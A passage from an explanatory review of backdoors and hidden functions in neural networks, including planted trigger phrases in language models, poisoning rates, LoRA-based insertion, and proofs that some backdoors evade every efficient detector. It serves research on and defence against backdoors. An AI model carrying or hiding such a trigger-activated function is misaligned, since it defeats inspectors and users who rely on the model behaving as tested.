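# Hidden functions in neural network subnetworks: what limits covert insertion and covert learning

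## Backdoors, subnetworks and the conditions a hidden function must meet

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted function that changes the model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the input and otherwise leaves it close to normal. The trigger may be a phrase, a pattern of pixels or a style of writing. The payload is the behaviour the trigger produces, such as a wrong label on an image or a sudden change of language. Papers on backdoors, which many of them call "trojans", began to appear around 2017, first about image classifiers and later about language models.

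A related term, covert learning, covers any training that gives a model a function its users would not notice in ordinary use. Some of these functions have no trigger, such as a faint, permanent shift in how the model writes. In cryptography, the term means an unrelated protocol that lets someone learn a function through an untrusted intermediary without revealing what they are trying to learn. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) introduced this protocol in *Covert Learning*, and Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) adapted it to quantum data in *Covert Quantum Learning*.

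### How a network holds what it has learned

A neural network is a calculation done in layers of simple units called neurons. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) gives the standard account. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. With two inputs, its output is h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Training repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This process doesn't assign a purpose to any single weight. A large language model has billions of weights and no list of what they are for, which is a good part of why a planted function can go unnoticed.

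Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, while feed-forward blocks, made of neurons, process each position separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. Each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position can draw on the whole input.

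Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width four, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and did at least as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks tried. After training, BA can be permanently added to W₀, giving a model with the same shape and speed as the original. A very small change to the weights can therefore add a new skill without leaving a visible extra part. Someone with the original weights could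 subtract them to see the change, but most people who download a model don't have them.

### A harmless backdoor in a public model

The Gaperon models are a convenient example because their developers openly planted backdoors with a harmless payload. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes a family of French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and released in full. The developers added English documents to the training data that switch to French after a fixed phrase of three Latin words, and others that switch to German after a second Latin phrase. Each phrase had 25,600 documents, and the models saw each document once. For the 8-billion-parameter model, trigger tokens made up roughly 0.000025% of its training data.

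Here the trigger is the Latin phrase and the payload is the switch to French. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Godey and colleagues measured it on 1,000 web documents that did not overlap with the training data. The smallest model switched to French in 91.2% of cases, the middle one in 98.9% and the largest in 99.3%.

Leakage is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway. For Gaperon, this would be the share of ordinary English passages that the model continues in French, but Godey and colleagues report no figure for it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured it on a similar English-to-German backdoor as clean accuracy, the percentage of untriggered outputs that stay in the original language, which is 100% minus leakage.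 The paper also tested phrases that resemble the trigger. This is useful because a model can learn a broader trigger than the one its developers planted, as Gaperon-8B did. Kulumba and colleagues found that four of the five rearrangements of its three Latin trigger words succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal about 70%. When they instead shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model still favoured French words over English ones as the next token on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real phrase. The 12% is only loosely a leakage rate, because it measures the model's preference at one step and not the text it would go on to write.

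Clean performance is how well a model does its ordinary tasks when no trigger is present. Showing that a backdoor left clean performance intact requires a comparison with the same model without the backdoor. No such model exists for Gaperon, because every released version was trained on the poisoned documents. The Gaperon models do trail others of their size on several benchmarks. Godey and colleagues attribute this to a limited computing budget and to their design choices, above all filtering the data for good writing. This explanation is very likely right, given how few documents were poisoned, but the released models are not enough to confirm it.

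### What the attacker controls

There are three routes by which a backdoor can enter a model, and they differ in what the attacker has in hand.

An attacker may control only some of the training data, while someone else honestly trains the model on a dataset that includes the attacker's examples. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of documents and change nothing else. Gaperon's triggers also entered through the training data.

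An attacker who controls the training procedure can do more than one who controls only the data. For example, a company that rents out computing power and trains a customer's model can alter the data, but also the learning rate, the order of the examples or the loss function.

Finally, an attacker may have the finished weights and edit them directly, which needs no poisoned data. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists several such methods. It classifies threats by whether the victim obtained a dataset, a training service or a ready-made model from an outside party. These categories match the three routes only roughly, because a ready-made model could have acquired its backdoor by any of them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses a finer division into six "attack surfaces",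 which include tampered software libraries, training shared among many participants, and changes to a model already in use.

The attacker's side is more informative about the limits of insertion than the victim's, because the attacker's level of control determines whether they can choose where the function goes. An attacker who edits weights can pick the neurons and write the function into them, which creates a placed subnetwork. If the attacker only contributes documents, training determines the location, and the result is a trained-in backdoor.

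Gao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from two other kinds of attack that are easily confused with them. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a model, which nobody need have tampered with. The alteration exploits an existing weakness and usually works on only one input, whereas a backdoor's trigger is chosen freely by the attacker and works across inputs. Conventional data poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, so its victims tend to notice. A backdoor has to preserve the model's general accuracy, so a good score on ordinary test data is no evidence that a model is free of one.

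### The first experiments, in 2017

The early papers studied small image classifiers, but they already contain much of the later argument. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they reach a target accuracy on images held back for testing. Their first model read handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner of the image, and the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of images with this pattern. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

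The next experiment used American street signs, with a sticker meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A yellow square worked on 90.3% of stop signs, while average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. A sticker with a picture of a bomb worked on 94.2%, but average accuracy fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked only average accuracy might have accepted the model with the bomb trigger, but checking each class separately would probably have raised suspicion.

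The last test was whether the backdoor survived retraining. A user adapted the American network to Swedish signs. Without the sticker, the retrained network was slightly more accurate than its clean counterpart, 74.9% against 72.7%. With the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network, so the backdoor survived in weakened form.

In the same year, Liu and colleagues studied networks bought from an outside vendor and got what looks like the opposite result. More than 99% of triggers activated their hidden function at first, but fewer than 6% did after the buyer continued training on legitimate data, which also lowered ordinary accuracy from 98% to 96%. The most likely explanation is that the retraining changed different weights. Gu's user retrained only the final layers and left unchanged the earlier layer containing the neurons that responded to the sticker,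 whereas Liu's buyer continued training the network that held the function.

### Two senses of "subnetwork"

In *BadNets*, the customer fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to fit the trigger detector into the existing weights. Gu and colleagues therefore reject the design they open with, which is probably what many people imagine when they hear of a hidden function. In that design, one network does the intended task, a second, smaller one detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first.

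"Subnetwork" can therefore mean either a group of neurons or weights that the attacker reserved in advance for the hidden function, or a part of the model that someone later finds produces the behaviour, whether or not anybody intended it. The street-sign network had a subnetwork only in the second sense. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual features) that became active only when the sticker was present, although nobody had designed them to do so. The digit network had formed dedicated trigger detectors in its first layer.

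A hidden function can also share components with the model's ordinary functions. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that triggers in the Gaperon models use many of the same attention heads that the models normally use to handle output language.

The difference between the two senses of subnetwork is clearest when measuring a backdoor's size. An attacker who places a subnetwork knows its exact size, having chosen the neurons, while the size of a discovered one depends on the analyst's tools and on how strong an effect has to be before it counts. A hidden function that is separate from the rest of the network should disturb it less, but it also gives an inspector something distinct to find and cut out. A function that uses the same components as the model's normal behavior may be harder to remove without damage.

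### Five conditions

The first condition for a hidden function is that the network has enough spare capacity, because its weights must implement the function in addition to everything else they do. It is not obvious in advance how much spare capacity a trained network has.

The hidden function must also leave normal behaviour intact, with clean performance near that of an honestly trained model and leakage near zero. How strict this condition is depends on who tests the model. The customer in *BadNets* checks a single accuracy figure, while a model with many users faces many varied informal tests.

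A hidden function must activate reliably in real conditions as well as on a test set. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A hidden change that has no trigger must instead show up consistently.

These demands can conflict. Gu and colleagues strengthened their attack by manually amplifying the sticker-detecting neurons twentyfold, which lowered accuracy on stickered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. But it also lowered accuracy on clean signs, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

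The function then has to survive later training, since people routinely fine-tune the models they download. A high success rate just after insertion is a poor predictor of whether it will. Souly and colleagues took language-switching backdoors that all worked almost perfectly and kept training the models on clean text. The backdoors faded slowly, at speeds that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training, but the experimenters could not find a rule that explained the pattern.

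Last, the function has to escape detection, which depends on what the inspector can do. An inspector with black-box access can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs, while one with white-box access can read all the weights. Even a suspicious finding may be hard to interpret, because clean image classifiers have weaknesses that look like triggers. Gao and colleagues describe patches that fool a clean model on almost any image and call them a kind of "ghost" backdoor. The strongest form of evasion is undetectability in a formal sense, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, gives constructions for it.

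## Whether a network has room for a second function

A hidden function has to fit into weights that already compute another function. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) state this requirement as a precise condition for binary classifiers. They start from the fact that two settings of the weights may agree on every naturally occurring input but disagree on inputs with a trigger. An attacker can then steer the learner towards either setting without reducing performance on natural inputs.

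### Memorization capacity

In Manoj and Blum's model, the learner chooses from a fixed family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and some member of the family labels every real input correctly. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, gives them the other class's label and puts them in the training data. To attack a spam filter, for example, the attacker could put an invisible mark on spam emails and label them "not spam". The attack succeeds if the learner chooses a classifier that makes almost no mistakes on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's label to almost every triggered one.

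Memorization capacity is the number of extra rules of this kind that the family can hold on top of a correct classifier h*. Formally, it is the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs with the following property. For each of the 2ᵏ ways to give every set one of the two labels, some classifier in the family assigns those labels and still agrees with h* on real inputs with probability 1. This is possible only if real inputs have zero probability of falling in the sets, so Manoj and Blum call the sets "irrelevant". The capacity is at most the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.

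For backdoors, the relevant capacity is the capacity on sets an attacker can reach by adding a trigger to real inputs. A successful poisoning attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

The attack can succeed with a number of poisoned examples proportional to (VC + log(1/δ))/ε, where VC is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. This number does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny.

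The impossibility result follows from two cases. If real inputs sometimes fall among the triggered ones, relabelling the triggered set causes errors on real inputs, so the attack fails by its own standard. If they never do, a successful attack shows that the family can give the triggered set either label, which contradicts the assumption that the capacity is zero.

### A classifier with one free weight

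For example, a linear classifier with two inputs computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels a case positive if the score is above zero. Suppose that in real data x₁ lies between 1 and 3 for positive cases and between −3 and −1 for negative ones, while x₂ is always 0. The weights (1, 0) classify all of this data correctly, and so do (1, 4) and (1, −4), because the second weight always multiplies zero.

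Suppose the trigger is x₂ = 1. With the weights (1, 4), a negative case with x₁ = −3 scores −3 without the trigger and −3 + 4 = 1 with it, so its label changes to positive. Every other negative case flips as well, since none is further from zero. With the weights (1, −4), the trigger instead turns every positive case negative. The second weight can therefore be chosen to give triggered inputs either label without changing how real inputs are classified, so the capacity is at least one. Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if real data occupy only s of the d dimensions of a linear classifier's input, the capacity is at least d − s. The handwritten digits in *BadNets* come close to this case, because the corner that held the trigger is normally blank.

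A second function has no room when the data vary in both inputs. Suppose real cases spread evenly over the rectangle with x₁ between −3 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the sign of x₁ still decides the correct answer. The weights (1, 4) now get 31% of real cases wrong. Any nonzero second weight causes some errors because it tilts the boundary between the classes, and real cases lie all along that boundary, so the capacity is zero.

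However, zero capacity only rules out a backdoor whose errors can be made arbitrarily small. In the same rectangle, a model with a second weight of 0.12 misclassifies only 1% of real cases, and the trigger flips 4% of the negative ones. An attacker who accepts some loss of clean performance can still make a trigger work on some inputs, as Gu and colleagues did with a bomb sticker on street signs.

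A learner can also remove the room for a second function by limiting the size of the weights. Manoj and Blum consider a learner who requires every score to be at least 1 in the right direction and allows no weight vector longer than 1/γ, where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest real case. The trigger may be no larger than γ. In the first version of the example, γ is 1 and the weights (1, 0) just meet the limit. Fitting a poisoned case such as (−1, 1) as positive would take a second weight of at least 2, which makes the vector too long. No permitted classifier fits the training data, and the learner can tell from this failure that something is wrong with the data. However, the learner must know in advance how wide the gap between the classes should be.

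### Existence and ease of learning

These theorems assume a learner that finds a classifier with no training errors whenever one exists. They establish whether a suitable classifier exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it or how strongly it would respond to the trigger. They also rest on the VC dimension, and Manoj and Blum note that arguments of this type do not explain how neural networks generalize to new inputs. The theorems therefore do not prove that every large network has room for a backdoor, though unneeded weights such as w₂ make the idea plausible.

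Later work on linear models comes closer to actual training. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to implant a backdoor, even if the attacker knows none of the individual training examples. When real data never vary along the poisoned direction, the poisoned linear model gives the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. However, the poisoned example may have to be very large compared with ordinary data, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a data filter would detect it.

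A stronger trigger in the training data isn't always better for the attacker, though. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes linear classifiers trained on a limited number of high-dimensional examples, with the trigger's strength at test time held fixed. For squared-error training, the classifier's weight on the trigger is approximately Aα/(B + Cα²), where α is the trigger's strength in the poisoned examples, and A, B and C depend on the data, the share of poison and the training settings. This weight rises with α, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls, because a small weight is enough to fit examples with a very strong trigger. In the two-input classifier, if the poisoned examples have x₂ = 100, a second weight of 0.04 is enough to fit them, and a trigger of x₂ = 1 then adds only 0.04 to the score.

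Flynn and colleagues also found that attacks work best along the directions in which clean data vary least, which is a graded version of the free coordinate. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, showed both patterns on two classes of photographs when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. For real networks, then, it is probably more useful to ask how much a backdoor reduces performance on clean data than whether the capacity is exactly zero.

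### Several networks in one set of weights

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, tested a real network for spare capacity. They trained one ResNet50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, on up to four unrelated tasks. With its weights in their normal order, the network performs a public task. A secret key, which can be as short as a password, determines how the weights are shuffled within each layer, and the shuffled network performs a hidden task. Training reduces the combined error of all the orderings.

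The four tasks were to recognize ten kinds of object (CIFAR10), a hundred kinds of object (CIFAR100), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, batch normalization | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| Four tasks, batch normalization | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |
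| One task, group normalization | 93.35 | 68.22 | 97.87 | 97.83 |
| Four tasks, group normalization | 90.04 | 65.81 | 96.75 | 97.11 |

Normalization layers rescale the activity inside a network. Batch normalization does this with averages stored during training, and each hidden ordering needs its own set of them. An inspector who finds four sets in a network that supposedly does one thing has good reason to be suspicious. Group normalization computes the scale separately for each input and leaves no such trace, but with four tasks, accuracy on CIFAR10 then falls by 3.3 points instead of 0.6. The version with the smaller drop in accuracy is therefore easier to detect. With only one hidden task, the drop on CIFAR10 stayed below one point even under group normalization.

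A network's spare capacity is limited. When Guo and colleagues trained ten orderings of the same weights on the same dataset, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR10 and 2.9 on CIFAR100, and the smaller ResNet18 consistently lost more. Each of K networks sharing the same weights did about as well as a separate network compressed to 1/K of the size. This suggests that ResNet50 is much larger than these tasks require, and a model trained on a harder task might have less spare capacity.

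To run the hidden network, someone must have the key and use software that reorders the weights. This differs from a backdoor, because no image can make the public network do the hidden task. The scheme is therefore better suited to smuggling a model out of a company, which is the use Guo and colleagues had in mind, than to attacking the people who use the model. The hidden network isn't a subnetwork either, since the public and hidden tasks use the same weights throughout the network.

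### What the NP-completeness theorem covers

Guo and colleagues also argue that an inspector without the key could not find the hidden network, even with white-box access and knowledge of the hidden task. They frame the inspector's problem as deciding whether any reordering of a given network's weights brings its average error on a labelled dataset below a given threshold, and they prove that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed reordering is easy, but a fast method that always gave the correct answer would also solve a huge range of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

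In one of their proofs, Guo and colleagues translate logic puzzles into networks. The solver of each puzzle must set variables to true or false so that exactly one of the three terms in each clause is true. Guo and colleagues construct a linear model whose weights are all +1 or −1, standing for true and false, and turn each clause into a data point. Every true term adds 1 to the model's output and every false term subtracts 1, so the output is −1 when exactly one term is true. An arrangement of the weights that gives −1 on every data point therefore solves the puzzle.

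This is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method handles every instance. But the instances in the proof are linear models built from puzzles, and there is no reason to think that a trained ResNet50 resembles them. A detector could fail on all the puzzles and still work on every network that anyone would train. Cryptographers need a stronger kind of hardness, in which randomly drawn instances are hard, and Goldwasser and colleagues rely on such assumptions for their undetectable backdoors.

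Honest networks also often have room for a second function, so finding room doesn't show that a network is hiding one. Guo and colleagues took networks with no hidden task and reordered their weights to match, as closely as possible, those of a network for a different task. A CIFAR100 network reordered this way classified CIFAR10 images with 90.6% accuracy. A network deliberately hidden alongside CIFAR100 reached 92.84%, so an inspector who treated 90% accuracy as evidence of hiding would accuse innocent people.

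The likely reason is that the reordering carries a lot of information. One ResNet50 layer with 36,864 weights has about 10^152,336 possible orderings, so specifying one takes roughly 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 per weight. A password can't supply that much, so if a short key unlocks a working network, the hidden function must be in the weights themselves.

### How much information a weight can store

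Experiments on memorization give a rough estimate of how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences of tokens. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. A random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the sequence can be encoded in 200 bits using the trained model, the model has stored the other 504. The total amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

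The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the model and the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits, with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for synthetic facts at the lower end. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small transformers that memorized random labels.

An attacker can train a LoRA adapter (the added matrices) and merge it into a model, so measurements of LoRA are especially relevant to planted functions. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits per weight, an adapter of width 16 on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes, though this extrapolates from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Adapters on the feed-forward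 blocks stored 1.5 times as much as equally large ones on the attention layers, and more than four times as much in one of the larger models.

The training method also limits what an attacker can insert. Tan and colleagues planted random secret codes in the training data of a small language model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the answers, stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own correct attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed the codes. An attacker who controls only the rewards might have the same problem inserting a payload that the model would never produce by itself, but the test covered only one model and one simple reward.

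*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the counting argument behind any upper limit on storage. W weights of b bits each can have at most 2^(bW) settings, so they can produce at most that many behaviours. A model that can store every possible assignment of V values to K keys therefore needs bW ≥ K log₂ V. This limits the size of a table of arbitrary facts, or a stolen dataset, that an attacker could hide in a model.

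Capacity hardly constrains an ordinary backdoor. Specifying a nine-token trigger, the length of Gaperon-8B's, takes about 153 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, while 8 billion weights could store almost 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits each. A payload such as switching to French adds few bits, because the model can already write French.

The storage figures are less helpful for estimating spare room because they come from models that did nothing except memorize. A model that has already learned from trillions of tokens may have no idle weights, only weights that it can repurpose by losing some of what they already do. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize individual passages until they are full and then begin to replace this detail with general patterns, so a full model can still take in new material by losing some of what it stored. A count of bits also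 doesn't show how much computation a function needs. A rule that takes a few words to state may still require many neurons over several layers, and finding out how many requires experiments that write payloads into chosen neurons.

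## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

An ordinary network has more than enough capacity for a backdoor, so an inspector cannot rule one out without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that backdoors in certain networks can be hidden from every efficient detection method. Later results cover other kinds of network, but each needs an extra assumption or an unusual kind of honest model, or gives a weaker guarantee.

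### What "undetectable" means

In the proofs, a customer, such as a bank, hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company runs a training algorithm called Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). A dishonest company runs a different algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can use a third algorithm, Activate, to turn an application x into a slightly different one, x′, for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The definition caps the distance between x and x′, so the change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants whom the bank would otherwise refuse.

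Unlike a sticker, the trigger here may be different for every input, and computing it takes the key.

To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an inspector who receives one classifier without knowing whether Train or Backdoor produced it. The inspector's advantage is the probability of flagging a classifier from Backdoor minus the probability of flagging one from Train. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c as n grows. The guarantee is called black-box or white-box undetectability, depending on what access the inspector has.

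Measuring accuracy on ordinary data is an efficient test, so a proof that no efficient test can detect a backdoor also proves that the backdoored model is almost exactly as accurate on that data as an honestly trained one.

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest algorithm, because the definition compares the backdoored classifier with that algorithm's output. The results below differ largely because they use different definitions of an honest model.

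### A signature as the trigger

The most general theorem in the 2022 paper uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones.

The backdoored classifier treats each input as a message with a possible signature attached. A small extra circuit checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the original classifier's output is unchanged. If it is valid, the circuit replaces that output with the one the attacker encoded in the input. The private key is the backdoor key, and the attacker activates the backdoor by using it to write a valid signature into unimportant parts of the input.

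Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor is black-box undetectable because an inspector who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature. It is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who sees many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

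An inspector with white-box access still cannot find a triggered input, but may well notice the circuit that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit in this version, although they show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep. The circuit is a clear example of a placed subnetwork, and it is close to the two-network design that Gu and colleagues rejected in *BadNets*.

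The same paper also proves that any network can be rewritten as one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and that later training by gradient descent cannot change. The rewriting works like an error-correcting code, in that no small change to a single weight affects the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the weights as they are. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this property. In practice, though, a user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect on the model.

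### Tampering only with the random numbers

The 2022 paper also proves white-box undetectability for a much narrower class of networks, random Fourier feature networks. The trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. Training sets only how much each unit counts towards the final sum, and the sign of that sum is the classification.

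A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. The dishonest trainer draws the first-layer weights so that adding one secret vector to any input moves every unit's angle by about half a turn, plus some whole number of turns, which doesn't affect the cosine. Every unit's output then changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classification flips. With honestly drawn weights, the same vector would move the units' angles by unrelated amounts.

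The tampered weights look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the secret vector. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling them apart is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second version, for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for any negative sum, relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

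The company trains on the customer's own data with the agreed algorithm and changes only the random numbers. A customer could therefore demand a mathematical proof that the training ran as specified and still receive a backdoored model, unless the customer also controlled the source of the random numbers. The result also limits how well anyone can certify robustness. Even if a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a dishonest trainer could produce one that no efficient test can distinguish from them but that a small change to any input can fool.

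This network has no separate subnetwork for the backdoor, because every hidden unit serves both the ordinary classification and the hidden flip.

The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer samples at random and never updates. Practitioners normally train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. Activating the backdoor also means adding the same vector, the key, to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after can recover the key by subtraction.

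A more serious doubt is whether the key gives an attacker any useful advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an outsider without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples against the cosine network than the backdoor provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the backdoor needs a far smaller change to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but they did not prove that an outsider attacking this network would need the larger change. The new result does not affect their proof that the backdoor is undetectable.

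### Honest models that are already obfuscated

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes this idea precise by requiring that, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Known constructions achieve this under well-studied assumptions but are still far too slow for practical use.

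In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues use obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that honest companies obfuscate their models too. An honest company would train a network, convert it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might do this to protect its trade secrets and training data.

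The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. The honest circuit gains an extra check, which runs part of the input through the generator and compares the result with a fixed 256-bit number. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. If the fixed number is truly random, the chance that even one input can pass the check is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, so the circuit almost certainly behaves as before. Obfuscation then hides the addition of the check.

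Now suppose that the fixed number instead comes from running the generator on a secret seed. Anyone who knows the seed can pass the check and switch on the backdoor, but nobody else can efficiently tell that the number isn't random. The honest and backdoored models are therefore indistinguishable. Adding a signature check stops people who see triggered inputs from making new ones.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a hard logic puzzle could not replace the generator, because such puzzles are known to be hard only in the worst case. The same is true of the problem in Guo and colleagues' NP-completeness theorem.

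This is the most powerful hidden function in any of these results, because when the check succeeds, the model can run any other program the attacker chooses. For a language model, that program could be a complete second model that behaves maliciously.

A key is harder to hide in text than in numerical input, because a prompt has no insignificant last digits in which to write it. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore hide the key in the prompt's wording by steganography (concealing one message inside another), and they have to assume that a suitable steganographic function is available. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A customer who expected an ordinary transformer and received an obfuscated circuit would notice immediately, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply in that case.

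### Noise added to pretrained image classifiers

The random-features proof works because the honest weights follow a known distribution, which the attacker can imitate. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by supplying their own distribution.

The attacker starts from a trained image classifier and searches for a faint pattern of pixels that pushes the network's internal activity in one secret direction. The attacker then changes only the final, fully connected layers, adding random noise and a signal along the secret direction to some columns of their weights. When the pattern is present, the altered weights carry the signal forward to the class the attacker has chosen.

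The proof relies on sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether t random vectors, each with d entries, are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only k of the entries. Researchers believe that no efficient method works when θ, the extra variance relative to the noise, is much smaller than k√(log d / t). Under this assumption, Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can distinguish weights with noise and signal from weights with noise alone, except with an advantage that tends to zero as the layers get wider. They can't say how fast it does so, so the guarantee is weaker than that of the 2022 theorems, where the advantage is negligible.

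They tested the attack ten times on each combination of three architectures and three datasets. On CIFAR10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. On house numbers it ranged from 75.5% to 95.5%, and on German traffic signs from 60.8% to 75.0%, with very large differences between runs. Not all of this was due to the backdoor, because on house numbers the trigger sent 28.6% of images to the target class in the convolutional network even before the attack, compared with 75.5% afterward.

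Choudhary and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their detailed results show a wider range, from 0.2 points for the vision transformer on CIFAR10 to 9.1 points for ResNet-18 on images of house numbers.

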